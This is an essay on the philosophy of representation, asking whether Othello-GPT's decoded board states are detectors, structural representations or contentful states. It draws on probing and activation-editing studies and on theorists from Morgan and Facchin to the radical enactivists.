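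Othello-GPT also predicts the next move and then receives the actual one. During training, an algorithm outside the network compares the two, but this improves how the network handles later games rather than correcting the board in the current one. After training, the weights stay fixed, so any correction would have to happen in the activations.

Some evidence suggests that the activations register illegal moves. When Cao and colleagues replaced legal moves with illegal ones, a linear probe could distinguish the legal moves from the illegal ones with 89% accuracy in games it had not been trained on. But the error here is in the input, and the network may have tracked the position perfectly up to that point. They also did not test whether later layers use this information.

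*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that probes perfectly distinguished legal boards from unreachable ones in the activations of game-playing language models, partly because the two kinds differed in simple counts. The models never acted on the difference and proposed moves on the unreachable boards too. This is not surprising, since training had not taught them to flag such boards, but it means that a probe can read signs of an error from a model's activations without the model using them to detect the error.

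Othello-GPT sometimes undoes mistakes in its own activations. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc at a single layer, the next layer could restore the original colour, and Lin and colleagues found that later layers correct a crude rule about flipped discs. But a layer can overwrite a wrong value without detecting that it was wrong. Similarly, if someone briefly bends a thermostat's strip by hand, it may spring back to the shape set by the room's temperature, but we wouldn't say the thermostat had detected an error.

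The next move can distinguish the two because it can contradict the network's board. In the diagram, White has just played c5, and asterisks mark Black's legal replies. The board on the right wrongly shows d4 as white.

```
   real board          d4 wrongly white
   b c d e f           b c d e f
3  . . B . .        3  . . B . .
4  . . B B .        4  . * W B .
5  . W W W .        5  . W W W .
6  * * * * *        6  . * * * .
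```

If Black now plays f6, the move is evidence that d4 is black, because it is legal only if f6 and d4 flank the white disc on e5. The move e6 is legal whether d4 is black or white, so it gives no such evidence. Neither move changes d4 on the real board. An experimenter could run the network once with each as the latest move, edit d4 to white at the same middle layer both times, and measure how fully the later layers restore it to black. If, across many positions, they restored the edited square more fully after moves that contradict the edit, like f6, than after neutral moves, like e6, that would suggest that the network uses the contradiction to correct its board. If they restored it equally in both cases, they would probably just be rewriting the square from the list of moves.

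## Is a set of detectors already a structural representation?

Sixty-four detectors that work independently of one another already mirror something about the game. Suppose that each state of each square has its own direction in activation space, that every direction has length 1, and that all of them are perpendicular to one another. Three states for each of 64 squares make 192 directions, which fit easily into 512 dimensions. Let $u_{s,c}$ be the direction for state $c$ on square $s$, and $b(s)$ the state of square $s$ on board $b$. The vector for the whole board is then

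$$x(b) = \sum_s u_{s,b(s)}$$

If we subtract one board's vector from another's, every square with the same state on both boards cancels out. Each remaining square leaves the difference between two perpendicular vectors of length 1, which has a squared length of 2. These differences are also perpendicular to one another, so their squared lengths add up:

$$\lVert x(b) - x(b') \rVert^2 = 2\,D(b, b')$$

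where $D$ is the number of squares on which the two boards differ.

The table applies this to the opening shown earlier. It compares the boards first by disc colour, then by the network's coding of discs as "mine" or "yours".

| Boards compared | Squares that differ in colour | Squared distance | Squares that differ in the network's coding | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before play and after d3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
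| After d3 and after c5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Before play and after c5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Under the colour coding, boards one move apart are closest together. Under the network's coding, they are no closer than boards two moves apart, because every move changes whose discs count as "mine". Under both codings, though, the distance between two vectors gives exactly the number of squares on which the boards differ. Newman's objection doesn't apply here, just as it didn't apply to the cosines discussed earlier.

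This structural similarity between whole boards follows automatically from having the detectors. It holds however we assign the directions to the squares, so it doesn't reflect which squares are next to each other. It also helps little in finding legal moves. Turning d5 from white to black in the opening removes two of Black's legal replies and adds two others, while flipping a1 in Baldwin's example should have left the legal moves unchanged, even though both edits move the vector by the same distance.

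Philosophers have nevertheless taken distances like these as evidence of structural representation. In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) quotes Paul and Patricia Churchland's claim that distances between clusters of activity in a trained network are "literally isomorphic" with similarities among categories in the world. The calculation shows that independent detectors can produce such a match. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga points out that such claims need a test that weakens only the match between relations.

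### Morgan's argument that the two kinds coincide

Morgan thinks every structural representation is a detector, and vice versa. He takes the best version of the structural account from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel. For Gallistel, one system represents another if there is a homomorphism between them (a mapping that preserves relations but may send several items to one), causal influence from the represented system maintains this mapping, and the mapping guides behaviour towards that system.

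Structural matches are so common that Morgan relies on both causes and use to pick out the right one. But once the structural account includes a causal condition, every structural representation has to respond to its target, as a detector does.

Morgan argues that detectors are structural representations because they are measuring instruments. A thermostat's strip, for example, can measure temperature only because relations among its shapes preserve relations among temperatures. Some detectors have just two states, but he sees no difference in principle: "An oil light is no less a measuring instrument than a fuel gauge". Dretske already required that a system use a detector because of what the detector responds to, so Morgan concludes that Dretske's and Gallistel's accounts are nearly the same theory in different words.

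Morgan's main example is the biological clock that keeps animals in step with day and night. Both Gallistel and Dretske count it as a representation. A Somalian cavefish whose ancestors lived for millions of years without sunlight has a 47-hour clock that doesn't respond to day and night, and that clock isn't a representation on either account. Plants have working clocks too, so Morgan infers that structural representations aren't distinctively mental. He thinks memory and imagination require a richer kind of representation, which a creature can use when the thing represented is absent.

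Morgan also argues that one of Ramsey's objections to detectors applies to structural representations. In Ramsey's example, a gardener who plants a tree for shade relies on how its shadow depends on the sun, but doesn't use the shadow as information about the sun. Ramsey concludes that relying on such a dependence isn't enough for representation. Morgan points out that the length of the shadow also mirrors the height of the sun, so the gardener relies on a structural match without representing anything either. A defender of structural representations could reply that the match must guide behaviour towards the sun itself, but a defender of detectors could require the same of the dependence.

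Both halves of Morgan's case have weak points. The causal condition doesn't fit Ramsey's car well, because the bends in the road didn't cause the bends in the groove. And the homomorphism in a simple detector is close to trivial. An oil light has only two states, so any difference between them can match the difference between enough oil and too little. In the code described above, the three states of a square are equally far apart, which mirrors only the fact that they are different. The code doesn't mirror the fact that on a real board a disc can change from "mine" to "yours" but an occupied square can't become empty.

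On Morgan's view, the square states decoded from Othello-GPT are already structural representations, because they vary with the board and guide the choice of moves. But this is a modest result, since a plant's circadian clock meets the same standard.

### Does the way a system reads its states supply the structure?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answered Morgan with a thermostat whose shapes are out of order. Critics reply that the thermostat's wiring must still treat the shapes as standing for temperatures in the right order, so the order is present for anyone who knows how the system reads them.

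The critics illustrate this with a sheet of brain cells on which four active cells form the outline of a square. Suppose we move all the cells into a single row without changing how later processes use them. The row no longer looks like a square, but the later processes still treat the same cells as above or beside one another. The critics conclude that the cells resemble a square as much as before.

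This reply would make the decoded board a structural representation even if all its directions were perpendicular. Othello-GPT's line neurons combine the states for d6, d5, d4 and d3, so the network treats these four states as a line whichever way their directions point. But the same reasoning would count any lookup table that gives the right answers as a structural representation, and Shea's account rules that out. The row of cells may also be a better example of a structural representation than Othello-GPT. If a single process treats "above" the same way across the whole row, the relation has a systematic effect, whereas Othello-GPT seems to have separate neurons for separate lines.

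### A difference of degree

Some philosophers reach Morgan's conclusion with a different argument. Their example starts with a scale whose spring stretches by a centimetre for each full gram of load. A coarser spring stretches only at every second gram, the next at every fourth, and so on. The last stretches only when the load reaches 100 kilograms, so it works as a switch. Each spring seems to represent weight in the same way as the one before it, only less precisely. So if the first is a structural representation, the last must be too, and detectors are just the coarsest structural representations.

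The argument shows that precision comes in degrees, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski don't distinguish maps from detectors by their precision. A shopkeeper who subtracts the weight of an empty jar from that of a full one uses the relation between two positions of the spring, while an alarm that sounds at a certain weight could use the same spring but only one of its positions. The number of states changes along the series of springs, but this doesn't settle whether anything uses the relations among those states.

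The philosophers who use the springs also agree with Shea about the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. They think that each call is a very simple structural representation of a predator, but that the three calls together are not a structural representation of how high up the predators live. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, agrees that a collection of structural representations need not be one itself. A thermometer in one room and a hygrometer in another may each mirror something, though the pair mirrors nothing. Likewise, putting a map of Sydney above a map of Rome doesn't create a false map on which Sydney lies north of Rome.

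Whether a set of detectors is a structural representation matters more for Othello-GPT than the dispute about single detectors. Even if each of the 64 states is a structural representation of its own square, together they may not be a structural representation of the board. The relations among squares would also have to contribute to the representation.

### Facchin's opposite conclusion

Facchin accepts that detectors and structural representations overlap, but concludes that structural representations, like detectors, fail Ramsey's challenge. He assumes that detectors aren't representations, then argues that some of them meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions for structural representation. If he is right, a state can meet those conditions without functioning as a representation.

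The argument depends most on whether detectors meet the condition that the system use the similarity. Facchin grants that a thermostat doesn't depend on how similar its strip's shapes are to one another, but points out that it does depend on their order in time. If the room goes from cool to mild to warm, and the strip takes on its "warm" shape before its "mild" one, the thermostat will treat a mild room as a warm one. Facchin infers that every working detector exploits a match between the sequence of its own states and the sequence of conditions outside.

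However, no one can disturb this match without making the strip misindicate the temperature at some moment, and that error alone explains the malfunction. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account calls for a test that changes the relations between states while each state still corresponds to its own condition, which is therefore impossible here. The furnace also responds only to the strip's present shape, never to the order of its shapes. The same goes for a sequence of correctly decoded boards, which matches the game automatically.

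Facchin uses robots to argue that detectors can meet the remaining conditions. One robot had to keep a moving target in view. Its network included a touch sensor that fed its own noisy output back to itself, and when the target was out of sight, this sensor set the robot spinning in search of it. Facchin takes this to show that a detector can guide behaviour while decoupled from its target. Another robot compared the input to each sense with a prediction based on its other senses, and used the difference to drive its motors. He argues that this robot's detectors met all four conditions at once when it had to find a reward in a T-shaped maze.

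He then describes an imaginary smoke alarm for a building where fires give off a heavy, poisonous smoke that stays near the floor, where the alarm can't sense it, and lingers after the fire is out. An engineer therefore adds a capacitor, a part that stores electricity while the alarm senses a fire and releases it slowly afterwards. The longer the fire burns, the more heavy smoke there is and the more charge the capacitor holds, so the alarm keeps ringing for about as long as the smoke lasts. A timer connected to a heat sensor corrects false alarms by silencing the alarm if the room hasn't warmed up. Facchin argues that the capacitor now meets all four conditions, yet works as a battery and represents nothing.

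That last judgement is questionable. If the engineer chose the capacitor so that its charge runs down as fast as the ventilation clears the smoke, the charge stands in for smoke that the alarm can't sense, somewhat as an hourglass stands in for elapsed time. Facchin replies that the capacitor only stores and releases power, and that adding the timer doesn't change this. But Ramsey counts the groove in his car as a map, even though the groove only pushes a rudder. The robot that spins when it loses its target is a weaker counterexample. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's stricter description of offline use requires the inner process to resemble what would really happen, and the robot's noisy signal doesn't resemble anything the target does.

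Defenders of the four conditions can also accept that Facchin's more elaborate detectors are representations. That wouldn't make all detectors representations, since an ordinary smoke alarm has no use for its sensor when there is no smoke and cannot detect its own mistakes. They can instead make the conditions more precise, for example by specifying how much structure a system must use. Maley's *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* reports that Facchin has disavowed the argument because he had conflated different types of structural representation.

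The argument is still useful for research on Othello-GPT. An experiment might show that the network sometimes changes its board without a new move, or that it reacts to a mismatch between its board and the next move. To show that the board is closer to a map, the experiment would also have to show that the changes follow the rules of Othello, because noise can change a state from within and a simple comparison can register a mismatch.

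### What it takes to use a structure

Artiga suspects that Morgan and Facchin mean something different from their opponents by "using a structural correspondence". He distinguishes several meanings of the phrase in a series of increasingly strict definitions.

On the loosest definition, a system has a structural representation if it uses individual states and their correspondence with the target explains why using them works. Artiga agrees with Morgan that detectors meet this definition. For example, some crickets have a cell that fires rapidly when it picks up the ultrasound of a hunting bat. The cell's two levels of firing correspond to the presence and absence of ultrasound, and this correspondence explains why the cricket escapes.

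A stricter definition also requires the system to use the relations among its states. Suppose the cricket's cell normally fires 50 times as fast when it picks up ultrasound as when it doesn't, and a drug raises this to 100 times. If each level of firing still goes with the same condition, the cricket escapes as often as before, so it wasn't using the relation between the two levels. The same holds for a light-sensitive cell with many levels of firing, since a list of each level's separate effect could replace it. According to Artiga, a bee that has learned to connect yellow with nectar meets this definition. The strength of the connection in its brain should match how dependably yellow flowers contain nectar. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there learn a connection that stops being useful once the paint is gone.

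Artiga's next definition, based on Shea's account, requires some part of the system to respond to the relation itself. For example, one hypothesis about the brain is that when a neuron for "yellow" and a neuron for "round" fire in step, this signals to later neurons that the same object is both yellow and round. The strictest definition also requires several kinds of operation on the states, such as subtraction and weighting. Artiga's example is an insect that stores a snapshot of the view from a feeding place, later compares it with its current view, and moves in whatever direction reduces the difference.

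| What the system must do | Artiga's example | The decoded board in Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed because its states correspond to the target | Cricket's ultrasound cell | Meets the requirement, as edits to single squares show |
| Use the relations among the states | Bee's link between yellow and nectar | Unknown, because no edit has changed the relations alone |
| Contain a part that responds to those relations | Neurons that fire in step | Line neurons respond to combinations of states, which may not be enough |
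| Perform several kinds of operation on the states | Insect's snapshot | No clear evidence |

A line neuron responds when four states occur together, but this differs from neurons firing in step in the brain. Those neurons fire in step only some of the time, so whether they do carries information. In Othello-GPT, the activation vector contains the states of all 64 squares at every move, so their occurring together doesn't indicate that d5 and d4 are in the same line. That information has to come from the weights of the later neuron that reads the vector.

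A line neuron also resembles the insect with its snapshot. In the simple code used earlier, the neuron's total equals four minus the number of squares that differ from its pattern, so the neuron does the same distance calculation, measuring how far just four squares are from a stored arrangement. However, the insect uses the size of the difference to decide where to go, while the neuron's threshold discards everything except whether the match is perfect. A neuron with a lower threshold would use more of the measurement, but it would also respond to lines that don't make the move legal.

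Artiga doesn't think that strict definitions support the claim that structural representations are a special and particularly clear kind of representation. A loose definition counts too many things as structural representations. Under a strict one, any explanation may come from the added requirements, and the states that meet them may have too little in common to form a scientific kind. This is less of a problem for a single network than for a general theory, because an experimenter can investigate the question in each row of the table.

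### Maps and thermometers as analog representations

Maley proposes that structural representation is simply analog representation. In an analog representation, some quantity grows or shrinks with the quantity it represents. The liquid in a thermometer rises as the temperature rises, although a very small change in temperature may not move it. A digital thermometer, by contrast, replaces "14" with "15", and neither pattern of digits is greater than the other.

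Maley excludes relations invented to produce a match. Suppose a device shows 0°C as a height of 12 cm, 1°C as 44 cm and 2°C as 5 cm. We could define an order among these heights that follows the temperatures, but the device still wouldn't be analog, because the heights don't increase with the temperature. Excluding invented relations is another way to meet Newman's objection. It also distinguishes an ordinary thermostat from the one whose shapes are out of order, even though both control the furnace equally well.

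Maps and photographs are analog in more than one dimension. In a black-and-white photograph, positions on the paper correspond to positions in the scene, and shades of grey vary with the amount of light. A "you are here" map in a shopping centre is simpler. Each marker is either present or absent, with no quantity that can vary, so the structure lies entirely in the distances and directions between markers.

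A decoded Othello board should be compared with this last kind of map. None of a square's three states is greater than another, so any analog structure has to come from relations among the squares. If all the directions are perpendicular, the angle between two squares' directions doesn't vary with the distance between the squares, and the code is not an analog representation of the layout. It does have an analog structure for the number of squares on which two boards differ, because the squared distance between their vectors grows by two for each such square. Othello-GPT's code lies somewhere in between. Lee and colleagues found that nearby squares tend to have more similar vectors, but the tendency is loose and partly reflects the games themselves.

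Maley deliberately does not address what makes something a representation. He classifies things we already accept as representations, so we can use his proposal to determine which kind of representation the decoded board would be, but not whether it is one. For instance, a network's code might be highly ordered even if none of its later layers used it.

### When information and use are enough

On a more liberal view, representations need not be structural. Yetman, for example, holds that information counts as a representation if the network uses it. Millière and Buckner's three requirements lead to much the same verdict on Othello-GPT. Miłkowski has since become a pluralist too, and rejects the claim that only structural representations are genuine. For a pluralist, the decoded square states could be detectors and still be representations.

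The liberal standard is easier to meet than the structural one, but it still excludes decoded boards that the network doesn't use, such as those in Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer networks and in the last layer of Karvonen's chess network. The states in the middle layers of Othello-GPT meet the standard, and treating an edited state as a false representation of the board explains which illegal moves the network then predicts.

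Ramsey would object that a firing pin meets this standard too. A liberal can answer that many moves can depend on one decoded square, and many squares on one move, so a single false state produces many predictable mistakes, while a jammed pin produces only one. Whether this difference is large enough to matter is again a judgement about what the word "representation" should cover.

But we can't use the liberal standard to decide whether the network represents the layout of the board. On a version of Dretske's account that Facchin describes, a state indicates a condition only if it makes that condition more probable than it was before. An activation can indicate what is on d5, because that changes from game to game. But d5 is always directly below d4, so the probability of that is already 1 and no activation can raise it. A set of detectors can therefore carry all the information about a position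 and none about which squares are neighbours. If the network represents which squares are neighbours, it must do so through the relations among its states or tacitly, through its weights.

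## What is the decoded board about, and does it have content?

Even if an experiment showed that Othello-GPT uses the relations among its square states, those relations might match something other than the board, such as the pattern of legal moves or the statistics of the transcripts. If they did match the board, critics could still deny that the states have content, meaning that they represent the board in a way that can be accurate or inaccurate.

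### The board or the legal moves

In Othello, the position and the player to move determine the legal moves, so a network that encodes both has all the information it needs to work out those moves. The legal moves don't determine the position, because different positions can allow the same moves. In the opening shown earlier, after White's reply on c5, Black can play b6, c6, d6, e6 or f6, and these would still be the legal moves if d3 were empty. Near the end of a game, h8 may be the only empty square, and a great many arrangements of the other 63 discs let Black play there.

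A network that encoded only the legal moves would need just 60 yes-or-no states, one for each playable square. Othello-GPT's middle layers clearly encode more. Probes read almost every square correctly, which they couldn't do if the network discarded information about every square that didn't affect the next move. Edits also support this conclusion, because changing the encoding of one square can change several predicted moves, while changing a state that encoded one move's legality should affect only that move.

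Still, a network may encode the whole board but rely mainly on a coarser grouping of positions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes can often read several different codes from the same activations without showing which one the network uses. The paper therefore tests what networks learn from a few examples of a new task. One transformer predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but after further training to predict the force of gravity on a planet, its answers fitted a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

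### Which positions does a network treat as alike?

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1. They took a network that had learned to predict moves, trained it further on 100 labelled examples, and had it label other openings. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. Since the labels are random, no guess about a new board is better than another. But a network that generalises by board should always give the same label to two openings that lead to the same board, and give matching labels to different boards only about half the time.

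The examples came from 210 ten-move openings that all reach the same board, and from the shorter sequences those openings contain. The researchers chose them so that a network couldn't do well just by matching openings that contain the same moves in a different order.

The table shows how differently each network labelled pairs of openings. A score of 0 means the network always gave both openings in a pair the same label, and 1 means the labels matched no more often than chance. The first column is one minus the reported score for pairs with the same board. The RNN and the two Mamba networks, like the LSTM, carry information forward from step to step.

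| Network | Same board | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

A network that generalised perfectly by board would score 0, 1 and 1, while one that generalised only by legal moves would score 0, 0 and 1. All five networks treated boards with the same legal moves as more alike than boards with different legal moves, so Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks are biased towards the set of legal moves rather than the board.

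The scores fit a mixture better than a grouping by legal moves alone, because every network also treated openings with the same board as more alike than different boards with the same legal moves. Both gaps are hard to interpret, however. Openings that lead to the same board contain much the same moves, so a network might label them alike because the inputs are similar. Boards that allow the same moves probably differ on fewer squares than boards that don't, so a network that compared boards square by square could produce the same ordering. Comparing pairs of boards that differ on the same number of squares would show whether legal moves have a separate effect.

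It is also unclear how much of the grouping comes from learning to predict moves. An untrained transformer scored 0.29 for openings with the same board and 0.84 for openings with different boards. Training therefore made the transformer treat different boards as more alike but did not make it more consistent about the same board. We would expect this if training had taught it to ignore differences that don't affect the next move. But Vafa and colleagues split the score for different boards by legal moves only for the trained networks, so the grouping might have existed before training.

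In another experiment, the researchers trained networks further to fill in the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, its board often still had the same legal moves as the true one. The researchers take this to mean that the network recovers only as much of the board as it needs. But some of these agreements must be due to chance, because many mistakes about a single square leave the legal moves unchanged, as with d3 above. A fair comparison would put the same number of mistakes on random squares.

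The same study contains evidence that networks learn more than the legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It was also more accurate at identifying whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board (96.5% against 85.5%). Both tasks depend on discs all over the board, including many that don't affect the next move.

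The results are compatible with the edits if different layers do different jobs. Any new task has to be solved through the last layer, and by then Othello-GPT has mostly turned its board into scores for moves. Similarly, a satellite navigator stores a map of the roads and displays an arrow for the next turn. Many locations share the same arrow, but that doesn't show that the map fails to distinguish them. The middle-layer states are therefore most likely about the contents of the squares, while the last layer comes closer to encoding the legal moves. Running the labelling experiment on activations from each layer could test this.

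### Is the match with the board a by-product?

The decoded states might instead be about the game transcripts. Williams warns that a network's states may correspond to something in the world only because they correspond to patterns in text, which reflect the world. In some language models, for example, the words for similar colours produce similar activations. The model might be using the similarity of the colours or the fact that people write the words "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts. In the second case, the activations still match the colours, but that match doesn't explain the model's success.

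Williams proposes to tell the two structures apart by changing the activations to fit one better and the other worse, then seeing which change improves the model's success more. The test works only if the structures differ somewhere. Countries and their capitals are a suitable case because writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. If a model relies on which city is the capital, moving its activations towards the true pairs should help more than moving them towards the most frequent pairs.

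Williams follows Shea in taking the test's standard of success from the system's history. Most language models first learn to predict the next word, and this training rewards probable words whether or not they are true. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people went on writing "Warsaw". A model trained only on prediction would still succeed by answering "Warsaw". If developers then trained it on human judgements of honesty and helpfulness, truth would become part of its task, and the same answer would fail.

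Williams criticises an experiment on geography for using the wrong standard. The researchers pushed language models' activations away from those that matched a city's true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. Williams argues that because these models had learned only to predict text, the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not how true. They also didn't test any rival structure, such as how often place names occur together.

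Othello-GPT's training rewards only predicting the next move in a transcript. If the program that generated its random games had a fault and never played h1, the network would learn to give h1 almost no probability. Leaving out a legal move would be a mistake by the rules of Othello but a success by the standard of its training. If the fault instead stopped discs from flipping along one diagonal, the network would predict moves best with square states that matched the faulty board. On Williams's approach, that board would be the better candidate for the target of those square states.

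Predicting moves could still involve representing a board. Williams points out that a model whose only task is to predict text might do so by first representing the facts. The task determines what counts as success, but a separate test is needed to show which correspondence produces that success.

That test is harder to run for Othello than for capitals. Poland's capital can change while the texts stay the same, but the moves and rules of an Othello game fully determine the board. Most pairs of positions also differ in some later legal move, a fact that an earlier study by Vafa and others used in its tests of longer continuations. Someone who knew every possible continuation of every transcript could therefore tell most positions apart without thinking of a board. The structure of the position and the full structure of the text are nearly the same in Othello.

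Once an Othello disc's row, column and diagonals are all full, it can't flip again or affect the legality of any later move, though its colour still helps decide who wins. If probes read such discs as accurately as other discs on equally full boards, the network would be keeping information about the board that no longer helps predict legal moves. It might do so because it computes every square in the same way, but even that would suggest that its code tracks the squares rather than the possible continuations.

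An experimenter could also separate the layout of the board from the order in which players tend to fill it. In random games, successive moves may often be close together, so if nearby squares have similar directions, the similarity might reflect either the layout or the order of play. The experimenter could train a network on games where each player chooses the legal move farthest from the previous one, so that neighbouring squares seldom follow each other in the transcripts. A version of Williams's test would then be to adjust the overlaps between directions towards one pattern or the other and measure the effect on the predicted probabilities.

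### Can training on moves give a state content?

Suppose the state for d5 decodes as "yours" when the disc there is "mine". To call this a mistake, we need a reason why the state ought to match d5. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training provides one. Like Dretske, they think a state represents something if it carries information about it and evolution, learning or training favoured the state because it carries that information. Such a state has the function of tracking that thing, and is wrong when it fails to match it.

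*Asymmetric Communication* claims that nothing in a system determines which of its simplifications are mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière's view answers this claim, because it takes the standard for what counts as a mistake from the system's past. They can therefore agree that nothing in the system's present state sets that standard.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that learning to predict text can sometimes supply this kind of history. The same situation can usually be described in many ways, so a network can predict more efficiently by working out the situation first. For the 210 openings that lead to one board, for example, a network that computes the board can use one set of predictions instead of memorising each opening separately. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Othello-GPT's square states developed because they helped it predict legal moves in many different games. This gave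 the states the function of carrying information about the board, and they are accurate or inaccurate depending on the actual position.

Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this argument to certain domains. A board game has fixed rules, a fixed set of things to track and a clear distinction between legal and illegal moves, whereas ordinary text rarely has any of these. In a later blog post, they say that they make the case for prediction alone "more tentatively" than the case for models trained to be accurate. They also suggest that a network's contents may not match human concepts. Othello-GPT's coding of discs as "mine" and "yours" is a mild example, and a code that merged boards with the same legal moves would be a stranger one.

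If a state's content depends on its history, probes and edits can't establish that content by themselves. A network's random starting weights could happen to be identical to those of a trained network. Every probe and edit would give the same result on both, but on this view only the trained network's states would have functions, so only they could be wrong. Philosophers have long argued about a similar case, Donald Davidson's Swampman, who is a duplicate of a person created by chance. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's account partly because it doesn't require the relevant functions to come from biological evolution. The account therefore allows trained networks to have states with content, but not the chance duplicate, at least until it has some history of its own.

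*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) accepts that content requires a history of selection but denies that language models have the right kind. It concludes that the activations of a model trained only on prediction represent statistics of which words occur together, and that further training shifts what they represent towards what people believe. On this view, Othello-GPT's states would represent patterns in the order of moves, because training compared the network's predictions only with the next move in a transcript and never with a board.

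The objection is weaker for Othello than for ordinary text. Training selected the state for d5 by its effect on predicted moves, but the state had that effect because of the disc on d5. The program that wrote the transcripts had to track the discs to find the legal moves. It allowed d6 because d5 was white, so the position was one of the causes of the move the network learned to predict. Similarly, a frog's brain gets feedback on whether it has caught a fly only through the effects of eating one. In both cases, the selected state helped because of an earlier cause of those effects, the disc or the fly.

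A critic could reply that the network would have learned the same thing from identical transcripts produced another way, for example by a machine that printed random moves and happened to produce only legal games. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the resulting states would not represent a board, because there was no board for them to carry information about. The account therefore implies that two identical networks, trained in the same way on the same transcripts, can differ in content. Anyone who finds this implausible has a reason to look for the standard of accuracy in how the network works now.

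Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, raises a different doubt about theories based on selection. These theories became credible by explaining animals, whose ancestors survived by feeding and fleeing. A language model's training selects for suitable language, so any connection it has with the world derives from the people who rate its answers. No one rated Othello-GPT's moves, but one could say that its connection with the board derives from the program that generated the games. Even so, a derived connection doesn't obviously rule out content, since a person who has only read about a battle can still have a false belief about who won it.

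### The enactivist objection

Cojocariu also holds that basic minds deal with their surroundings without representing them. This position is called radical enactivism, and the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed it in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They argue that a correlation never amounts to content. Tree rings vary with a tree's age, but they have no content about its age that could be true or false. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can direct an animal's responses at particular things, as the frog's snapping is directed at flies. This explains what the response is for, but they deny that it also gives the frog an inner state that is true or false.

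In *Similarity-Based Cognition* (2021), Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Hutto apply the argument to structural representations. They accept that brains exploit structural similarities. For an enactivist, the match between a rat's place cells and the maze completely explains how the rat finds food, and adding that the cells describe the maze explains nothing more. One might compare the cells to a shoe, whose inside has roughly the shape of a foot. The wearer walks better the closer the match is, but a tight shoe isn't a false description of the foot.

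This objection goes further than Ramsey's, because radical enactivists deny that even a map the brain exploits has content. So they could accept positive results from every experiment on relations among square states and still say that Othello-GPT represents nothing.

A structuralist can reply that once something has fixed a map's target, the map's accuracy consists in how well its structure matches the target's, and content requires nothing more. If the match causes success, so does the accuracy. In the three-towns example, the traveller whose map has swapped labels goes to the wrong town because the map is wrong about which one is closer. The shoe is different because nobody uses it in place of the foot to learn about the foot, whereas a traveller, or a rat planning its route, uses the map in place of the territory.

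The reply depends on the phrase "once something has fixed the target". The maze resembles the rat's map as much as the map resembles the maze, but only the map can be inaccurate, so something besides similarity must make the maze the map's target. Structuralists usually appeal to use or to a history of selection. Enactivists object that these explain only what a system responds to, and that selection can't be used to decide between descriptions that always go together. Training that favours a state for tracking a white disc on d5 equally favours it for tracking whatever pattern of earlier moves puts a white disc there.

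Board games can help with part of this dispute by showing which of two structures a network's states follow when the structures differ. The tests would use discs that no longer affect any later move, and games that separate the layout from the order of play. No experiment can separate two structures that never differ, such as the disc on d5 and the full set of move sequences that put it there. A structuralist could then say that the state's content is indeterminate between the two, or that the simpler description gives the content. Neither answer would persuade someone who doubts that the state has any content.

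Edits can't settle the matter either, because a structuralist and an enactivist can predict the same illegal moves after an edit to d5. The structuralist would say that the network wrongly represents d5 as black, and the enactivist would say that it is in the state that normally accompanies a black disc on d5.

Evidence that the network itself corrects mismatches between its inner board and the game would be a stronger challenge to the enactivist. If later layers restored an edited square more fully when the next move contradicted the edit, the mismatch would affect what the network does and would not just be a comparison made by an observer. An enactivist could call this one more useful response to a correlation. But the network would be responding to a conflict between the inner board and the game, which is much harder to describe without saying that the inner board was wrong.
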